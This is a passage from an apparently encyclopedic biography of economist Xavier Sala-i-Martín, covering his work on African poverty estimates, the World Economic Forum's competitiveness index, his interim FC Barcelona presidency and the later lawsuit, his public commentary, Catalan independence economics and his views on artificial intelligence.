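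In a blog post, *Is African poverty falling?*, Ravallion agreed that Africa's poverty rate had fallen since the mid-1990s, but said the number of poor people had not, because the population had grown. Using a poverty line of $0.90 a day, which gave rates close to Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martín's, he counted 252 million poor people in 1996 and 256 million in 2005. He also thought the two economists were far too confident, since only 18 of 48 countries had had more than one survey since 1995 and most of the points on their graph were extrapolations from national accounts.

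In *The Clash of the Martins*, Sala-i-Martín (2010) replied that the goal was about the poverty rate, not the number of poor people, and about income, not consumption. He argued that a country with 4 million poor among 5 million people is poorer than one with 5 million among 100 million. He also argued that missing surveys could be partly made up for because inequality changes slowly, so a survey is informative about the years around it. Africa's GDP had clearly grown, so inequality would have had to rise sharply after 2000 for poverty not to have fallen, and he saw no sign of that. This is a reasonable defence of the direction of the trend, but it doesn't settle the speed, which depends on how much of the GDP growth reached poor households.

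In *Africa Is on Time* (2014), Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martín limited their main estimates to the 32 countries with at least two surveys. The poverty rate in those countries fell from 34 percent in 1990 to 21 percent in 2011, and they projected 16.7 percent for 2015. They expected that the whole continent would not reach the goal of halving its poverty rate until 2018, because of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The United Nations, using the World Bank's surveys, estimated in 2015 that the rate in sub-Saharan Africa had fallen from 57 percent in 1990 to 41 percent, a drop of well under half. The UN figures measure consumption, so they are not a direct test of the forecast.

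### Night lights and underreporting

Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martín used satellite images to test whether GDP per person or the survey average is the better measure, because places tend to get brighter at night as they get richer. *Lights, Camera … Income!* (2016) assumes that errors in measuring light are unrelated to errors in the national accounts or in surveys. If GDP per person grew by 5 percent in a country and the survey average by only 1 percent, the change in its lights would help show which figure is closer to the truth. Over many countries and years, the lights followed GDP much more closely than they followed survey averages, which added very little once GDP was known. An earlier version of the study used the resulting weights on GDP and survey averages to estimate poverty, which came out substantially lower than in survey-based work and fell substantially faster.

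The test is good evidence about average incomes. But light at night comes from factories, offices and street lamps as well as homes, and it cannot show who receives the income.

Pinkovskiy, Sala-i-Martín and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality Within Countries Is Falling*, took up the question of who underreports. They could not observe anyone's true income, but they could compare regions of the same country. If the rich hide a larger fraction of their income than the poor do, the gap between rich and poor regions should be smaller in surveys than in regional GDP. Leaving out random errors, their model is

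$$\ln y = \alpha + \beta \ln x$$

where $x$ is the income a person reports and $y$ is the true income. If $\beta$ is 1, everyone underreports by the same fraction, as the 2006 paper assumed. If it is above 1, the rich hide more. In India in 2017 it was about 1.24, so someone who reported ten times as much as a neighbour really had about 17 times as much.

This correction raises estimated inequality, but by a fairly constant amount over time, so the world Gini still falls. Pinkovskiy and colleagues estimated that just over 6 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2019, compared with 10 percent based on surveys alone. They also found that inequality within countries had declined since the mid-2000s, back to its level in the early to mid-1990s.

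The World Inequality Database, which uses tax records to correct surveys, shows no clear decline of this kind. In its data, the share of income going to the richest tenth of Indians rose by 8 percentage points between 2007 and 2019, whereas Pinkovskiy and colleagues estimate that it fell by about 4. Both estimates are uncertain because Indian tax data cover less than 2 percent of potential taxpayers, and regional GDP includes public spending that is often concentrated around the capital. *Another illusion*, a press article about the 2024 paper, put the finding more mildly, saying that inequality within countries had not risen and might have fallen slightly.

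### The Global Competitiveness Index

In *The making of the Competitiveness Index* (2012), Sala-i-Martín recalls that the World Economic Forum approached him in 2002. He spent about two years designing the index with Elsa Artadi, then a graduate student at Harvard, and with Forum staff, mainly Jennifer Blanke. The Forum already had two indices. Jeffrey Sachs and John McArthur had developed one for the economy as a whole, and Michael Porter of Harvard had developed the other for business conditions. In *The Global Competitiveness Index* (2004), Sala-i-Martín and Artadi wrote that they wanted to unify the two.

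Biographical notes variously call him the World Economic Forum's senior adviser, chief adviser or economic adviser, and disagree about when he started. *The Global Competitiveness Report 2010–2011* gives his title more exactly as Chief Advisor of the Centre for Global Competitiveness and Performance, a unit of the Forum. He also helped to write the reports, and is the first of six authors listed for the chapter on the index in *The Global Competitiveness Report 2013–2014* (2013).

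The Forum defines competitiveness as the institutions, policies and other factors that determine how productive a country is. The index divides these into twelve "pillars" in three groups, whose weights depend on how rich the country is. From 2007 the weights were:

| Group | Pillars | Below $2,000 per person | $3,000 to $9,000 | Above $17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirements | Institutions, infrastructure, macroeconomic stability, health and primary education | 60% | 40% | 20% |
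| Efficiency enhancers | Higher education, goods markets, labour markets, financial markets, technological readiness, market size | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Innovation factors | Business sophistication, innovation | 5% | 10% | 30% |

The weights change gradually for countries between these income bands. Sala-i-Martín explained the idea in an interview about the Davos forum, saying that what would make the United States more competitive differs from what would help Zimbabwe, which should first worry about producing things cheaply.

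Suppose a country scores 5.5 for basic requirements, 4 for efficiency and 3 for innovation, on a scale from 1 to 7. If it is in the poorest band, its total is

$$0.60 \times 5.5 + 0.35 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 3 = 4.85$$

In the richest band, the same scores give

$$0.20 \times 5.5 + 0.50 \times 4 + 0.30 \times 3 = 4.00$$

A country that became rich without improving any of its scores would therefore drop in the ranking. An extra point for innovation would add 0.05 to its total while it was poor and 0.30 once it was rich.

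The scores in the World Economic Forum's *Global Competitiveness Report* come partly from statistics and partly from a yearly survey that asks business executives to rate such things as their country's courts or roads. In the edition that introduced these weights, 79 of the 113 variables came from the survey. Executives answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and the Forum converts statistics to the same scale, with the worst country at 1 and the best at 7. If internet use ranges from 0 to 90 percent of the population across countries, a country with 45 percent scores 4.

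### Criticism of the index

Economists had long objected to the idea of national competitiveness. In 1994 Paul Krugman argued that countries do not compete as companies do, because trade can benefit both sides and living standards depend mostly on a country's own productivity. The Forum largely accepts this in its definition, but ranking countries still suggests that they compete with each other on productivity. Most academic economists ignored the Forum's earlier indices, and those who examined them questioned the underlying theory, the choice of variables and the way the variables were combined.

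Sala-i-Martín and Artadi gave the new index a clearer basis in growth theory, but the Forum estimated the weights by finding the combination that best explained countries' GDP per person. Rich countries were therefore bound to score well, so the close match between score and income is weak evidence that the index measures the causes of prosperity.

Another worry is the index's heavy use of executives' opinions. Benítez-Márquez, Sánchez-Teba and Coronado-Maldonado rebuilt the index using only its statistics, weighted by the correlations among them, and got a ranking close to the Forum's. The opinions seem to distort the overall order less than feared, though rich countries do well on almost any list of indicators.

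In a 2016 study of 114 countries covering 2006 to 2014, Aleksandra Kordalska and Magdalena Olczyk found that growth helped to predict later competitiveness scores more reliably than scores helped to predict growth. One possible reason is that executives give better ratings when business is good.

### The 2018 redesign and the end of the ranking

In *Drivers of Long-Run Prosperity* (2015), the World Economic Forum set out plans to update its index with newer ideas about innovation, education and finance. The new version, introduced in 2018, kept twelve pillars but gave each the same weight in every country, and scores ran from 0 to 100. The Forum had dropped Sala-i-Martín's principle that different things matter at different stages of development, arguing that poor countries need technology and innovation too. Switzerland, which had ranked first for nine years in a row, fell to fourth behind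 the United States, Singapore and Germany.

Singapore led the 2019 ranking, the last before the pandemic. The Forum paused the ranking in 2020 and published a special report on economic recovery instead. It had not resumed the ranking by 2024, when its *Future of Growth Report* assessed countries on innovation, inclusion, sustainability and resilience.

In July 2025 the Swiss newspaper SonntagsZeitung reported that investigators hired by the Forum had accused its founder, Klaus Schwab, of interfering with the competitiveness report for political reasons. Schwab denied wrongdoing, and the Forum announced in August that the investigation had found no evidence of material wrongdoing by him.

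## FC Barcelona and economics for the public

While he was developing the competitiveness index, Sala-i-Martín also became chair of FC Barcelona's Statutory Economic Commission, a consultative body that reviews the football club's finances. The club's members own it and elect a president and a board to run it, but for four weeks in 2006 his post as chair made him head of the club.

### Interim president in 2006

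Joan Laporta, a lawyer, won the club's presidential election in June 2003 and took office on the 22nd. The club's year ends on 30 June, so his board served only eight days of that year. Under the statutes, a board whose predecessor had left early served until June of its fourth year. Laporta's directors expected to stay until 2007, but if the eight days counted as their first year, their fourth ended on 30 June 2006.

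According to FC Barcelona's history of the period, the Catalan Sports Council backed the board's interpretation in August 2005, and the Catalan Sports Tribunal declined to discipline the directors in January 2006. But on 19 July 2006 a civil court ruled that their term had already expired, and the whole board resigned.

FC Barcelona's *Management Committee (2006)* explains that, under the club's rules, the chair of the Statutory Economic Commission heads the committee that takes over. Another chair, Ramón Adell, took charge under the same rule in 2015. The rule means that an outgoing president doesn't organise an election in which he is standing, but the commission is not fully independent of the board. At the end of Laporta's presidency, one of the commission's six members was a director, and the board had proposed the other five.

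Sala-i-Martín's committee had nine members and took over on 26 July. Its main job was to call an election, which it set for 3 September. Candidates needed a minimum number of members' signatures, and only Laporta collected enough, so he became president again on 22 August without a vote. During the committee's 28 days in charge, FC Barcelona's first team toured Mexico and the United States and beat Espanyol to win the Spanish Super Cup. In 2009 the club changed its statutes so that a new board would serve any incomplete first year in addition to its full term.

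### The lawsuit against Laporta's directors

Sala-i-Martín's CV lists him as treasurer and board member from 2004 to 2010. The judgment in a later lawsuit says he was on the board only from 27 April 2009 to 30 June 2010. The CV entry also mentions his time on the commission, which probably explains the earlier date.

Sandro Rosell succeeded Laporta as president in the summer of 2010, and his board reopened the accounts for the season that had just ended. Laporta's board had reported a profit of €11.1 million, but the new accounts showed a loss of €79.6 million, according to Football España's *Barca could appeal Laporta dismissal*. In October the members' delegates approved the new accounts and voted to sue. The club filed its claim against 17 former directors, including Sala-i-Martín, in July 2011.

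Spain's Sports Law of 1990 has a special rule for the four professional football clubs that remained members' associations when the others had to become companies. It makes their directors liable for losses during their time in office, to discourage them from spending more than the club earns. Directors of most companies do not have to repay a loss just because it happened while they were in office. Barcelona argued that it didn't have to prove anyone had been negligent.

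The claim covered all the seasons in which Laporta had been president. Martínez Borrego (2014), the judge in the case, recalculated the last one. In millions of euros, the two sets of figures were:

| Season | Club's claim | Judge's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | −63.8 | −63.8 |
| 2003–04 to 2008–09 | +94.7 | +94.7 |
| 2009–10 | −79.6 | −26.8 |
| Total | −48.7 | +4.1 |

Measured as a change in the club's net worth, the loss was slightly smaller, €47.6 million. The club asked each of the 17 for an equal share, about €2.8 million, although Sala-i-Martín had spent only 14 months on the board. The club included the whole loss from the 2002–03 season, but Laporta's board had been in office for only the last eight days of that season. Without that loss, the club's own figures would have shown a total surplus of €15.1 million.

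In August 2014, shortly before the trial, the two sides discussed a settlement. The former directors would publicly accept that Rosell's board had acted properly in proposing the lawsuit, and the club would ask its delegates to drop it. Fifteen of the 17 former directors agreed in principle, and only Laporta and Sala-i-Martín were opposed, according to SBD Global's *Barcelona Moving Ahead With Corporate Liability Action Against Former Club President* (2014), which summarises a report in the newspaper Marca. After meeting for more than six hours, the club's board decided to pursue the case.

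The judge dismissed the claim on 27 October 2014. He accepted several of the new board's corrections. For example, Laporta's board had recorded a €14.6 million gain from selling land that still belonged to the club. But he took €52.8 million out of the claimed loss for 2009–10, mainly for three reasons:

- The club had set aside €37.8 million for a dispute with the television company Sogecable. It settled the dispute in December 2011 but did not give the court the agreement, so the judge could not tell how much it had really lost.
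- The new board had cut the value of some land in Viladecans by €11.6 million. He found that this reflected its own decision to abandon a building project there, so the cost did not belong to the previous season.
- It had set aside €3.3 million in case the broadcaster Mediapro, which was insolvent, failed to pay a debt of €13 million. Yet it had set aside nothing for the more than €130 million a year that Mediapro owed under a newer contract.

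Without these amounts, Laporta's presidency had produced a small surplus, so the directors had nothing to repay. Martínez Borrego didn't have to decide whether someone who joined as late as Sala-i-Martín would have owed a full share. He still found a loss of €26.8 million for the last season, for which Laporta's board had reported a profit of €11.1 million.

The club appealed. It later reached an agreement with 12 of the former directors, and in February 2017 it dropped its demand for money from the other five. It still wanted the Provincial Court of Barcelona to rule on how to calculate a board's losses. In May 2017 the court dismissed the club's appeal, along with one by former directors who wanted the first judge's reasoning changed. According to the club, the court held that it no longer needed to settle the accounting question once the demand for money had been dropped.

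Laporta returned as president in 2021, and Sala-i-Martín became a vice president of the club's charitable foundation that year. FC Barcelona Foundation (2025) lists him as first vice president in its report for 2024–25. FC Barcelona (2026) reported that Laporta began another term on 1 July 2026. Sala-i-Martín is not among the 22 members of the club board formed that day, but the foundation has its own trustees. FC Barcelona Foundation's *Board of Patrons* names him as first vice president but is undated, so it is unclear whether he kept the post.

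### Columns, radio and television

Sala-i-Martín started writing for newspapers as a doctoral student, with a column in La Vanguardia in Barcelona from 1988 to 1990. He wrote for Avui in the late 1990s, for La Vanguardia again from 2000 to 2013, and then for Ara. In 2003 he won the Conde de Godó prize for newspaper opinion writing. He has also appeared regularly on Catalan radio since 2000, and in 2016 he had a programme that explained economics to children.

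His best-known television work is *Economia en colors* ("Economics in Colours"), which the Catalan public channel TV3 broadcast in prime time. The first series, in 2015, had eight episodes on subjects such as money, innovation and development aid. Another twelve followed in 2017–18, including one on the unintended consequences of well-meant policies and one on market failures. Sala-i-Martín says each episode had about half a million viewers. A book with the same title came out in 2015.

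In 2008 he had already made *Les bones intencions* ("Good Intentions"), a documentary for TV3 about whether aid to Africa works. In 2004 he founded the Umbele Foundation, a non-profit that helps people in Africa, and he was still its president in 2022.

He usually explains an idea through something familiar. In a 2025 interview with Ara, *Trump is destroying the engine that made America powerful*, he used running shoes to explain why a trade deficit is not theft. Nike makes shoes in Bangladesh, and Americans buy millions of pairs. Bangladesh buys little of what the United States is best at selling, such as financial services and AI. The United States therefore has a deficit with Bangladesh, but Americans got their shoes cheaply. If Nike made them at American wages, he said, they would cost $3,000. That is greatly exaggerated, since New Balance sells largely American-made running shoes for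 about $200, but his argument only requires that the shoes would cost more.

In the same interview, Sala-i-Martín made the more doubtful claim that the formula for the tariffs President Trump had just announced came from ChatGPT. The formula divided the US trade deficit with each country by US imports from it. If Americans buy $100 million of goods from a country and sell it $40 million, this gives 60 percent, which the White House then halved to 30. Chatbots had produced similar formulas when people asked them, but that does not show where officials got theirs.

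### A liberal in the European sense

Sala-i-Martín calls himself a liberal, which in Europe usually means someone who favours free markets and a limited state. His most successful book on the subject is *Economia liberal per a no economistes i no liberals* ("Liberal Economics for Non-Economists and Non-Liberals"), published in 2001 and in its seventh edition by 2022. In it he defends markets but leaves the state several jobs, such as protecting property, preventing monopolies and giving poor children a fair start. From 2000 to 2016 he was a trustee of Fundació Catalunya Oberta, a liberal think tank. He called environmentalism the religion of the 21st century in the title of an essay the think tank published in 2005. He has also defended globalisation by citing his finding that world poverty has fallen.

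His advice to Europe on the American tariffs was typical. Many politicians wanted to retaliate, but he told Ara that if Trump shoots himself in the foot, the answer is not to do the same. A European tariff on American goods makes them more expensive for Europeans. He wanted the rest of the world, which produces about three-quarters of global output, to trade freely without the United States. His advice leaves out the main argument for retaliation, that the threat of it might persuade the other side to lower its tariffs.

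### The economic case for Catalan independence

As early as 1998, Sala-i-Martín was writing about whether an independent Catalonia would be economically viable. In November 2012, as the independence movement grew, he and five other Catalan academics published a series of papers as the Col·lectiu Wilson, named after Woodrow Wilson, the American president who championed self-determination. The others were the economists Pol Antràs, Jordi Galí, Gerard Padró i Miquel and Jaume Ventura, and the political scientist Carles Boix. The group wanted Catalans to be able to decide on independence without fearing economic ruin.

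Their main economic argument was that independence would bring a "fiscal dividend". Catalans pay more to the Spanish state than it spends on them, and an independent Catalonia could keep the difference. The Catalan government put the 2009 gap at €16.4 billion, or 8.4 percent of Catalonia's GDP, counting only what the state spent in Catalonia. Including the benefits Catalans get from state spending elsewhere, such as on embassies and the army, reduced the gap to €11.3 billion, or 5.8 percent. The lower figure is a better guide to the dividend, because a new state would need its own embassies.

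The group also argued that pensions would be safe. Spain pays them from current workers' contributions, so there is no large fund for Catalonia to lose, and Catalan workers could keep paying Catalan pensioners. In another paper, whose title means "Two and Two Make a Thousand", they disputed predictions that trade with the rest of Spain would collapse.

Josep Borrell, an economist and former Spanish minister, and Joan Llorach attacked the fiscal figures in *Las cuentas y los cuentos de la independencia* (2015). Among other things, they objected to an adjustment for government borrowing. Suppose the state collects €80 from a region and spends €95 there, and the region's residents will eventually have to repay €20 of the state's debt. The region gains €15 before the adjustment but loses €5 after it, because the €20 is counted as tax already paid. The Spanish state borrowed heavily in 2009, and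 without this adjustment the gap of €16.4 billion almost disappears. The adjustment makes sense over the long run, since someone has to repay the debt. But a Catalan treasury could not have spent the €16.4 billion in 2009, because most of it was tax that nobody had yet paid.

Other economists found a smaller gap even with the adjustment. In 2014 Ángel de la Fuente, Ramón Barberán and Ezequiel Uriel estimated the 2011 gap for Spain's finance ministry at €8.5 billion, or 4.35 percent of Catalonia's GDP. The Catalan government's two figures for that year were 7.7 and 5.7 percent. Much of the gap arises because Catalans earn more than the Spanish average and so pay more tax, as rich people do within any country. That is a good answer to the complaint that Spain treats Catalonia unfairly, but it doesn't reduce the dividend.

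Even the ministry's figure comes to about €1,100 a year for each Catalan. But Catalans would gain nothing if independence also reduced their GDP by 4.35 percent, and the case for a dividend is weakest on this point. In "The Gains from Economic Integration" (2019), David Comerford and José V. Rodríguez Mora argued that regions of one country trade with each other far more than separate countries do, even within the European Union. If a new border reduced Catalonia's trade with Spain to the usual level between countries, Catalans would become poorer. The size of the loss would depend on the terms of separation, especially on whether Catalonia stayed in the European Union.

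### Robots and artificial intelligence

Sala-i-Martín published *La invasió dels robots i altres relats* ("The Invasion of the Robots and Other Stories") in 2018. At about that time he met the historian Yuval Noah Harari in Davos, and Harari's bleak forecast about artificial intelligence made him decide to study the subject. His book on it, *Entre el paradís i l'apocalipsi* ("Between Paradise and the Apocalypse"), came out in 2025. He ranks AI with agriculture, the steam engine and electricity because he expects it to make intelligence and new ideas cheaper.

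He argues that AI changes jobs task by task. A professor teaches, does research, marks exams and applies for grants, and he told Ara he would be thrilled if AI did the marking and the applications. He thinks hardly any job will lose all its tasks. The number of jobs could still fall. If marking takes 5 hours of a 40-hour week and AI takes it over, seven professors can do the remaining work of eight.

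He also does not expect people to work much less. If output per hour grows by 2 percent a year, then in about 116 years people could have today's standard of living by working 4 hours a week instead of 40. He thinks they will want the phones and holidays of the future instead, just as few people today would accept the living standards of the 1930s in return for more free time.

In April 2025 Sala-i-Martín did not think AI was intelligent yet. He defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems one has never seen before, and he described ChatGPT as a machine that predicts words. He added that "no mathematical theorem" rules out machines surpassing people. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*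 (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude had no existing solution to copy because nobody had ever solved the problem, so its work meets Sala-i-Martín's definition of intelligence.
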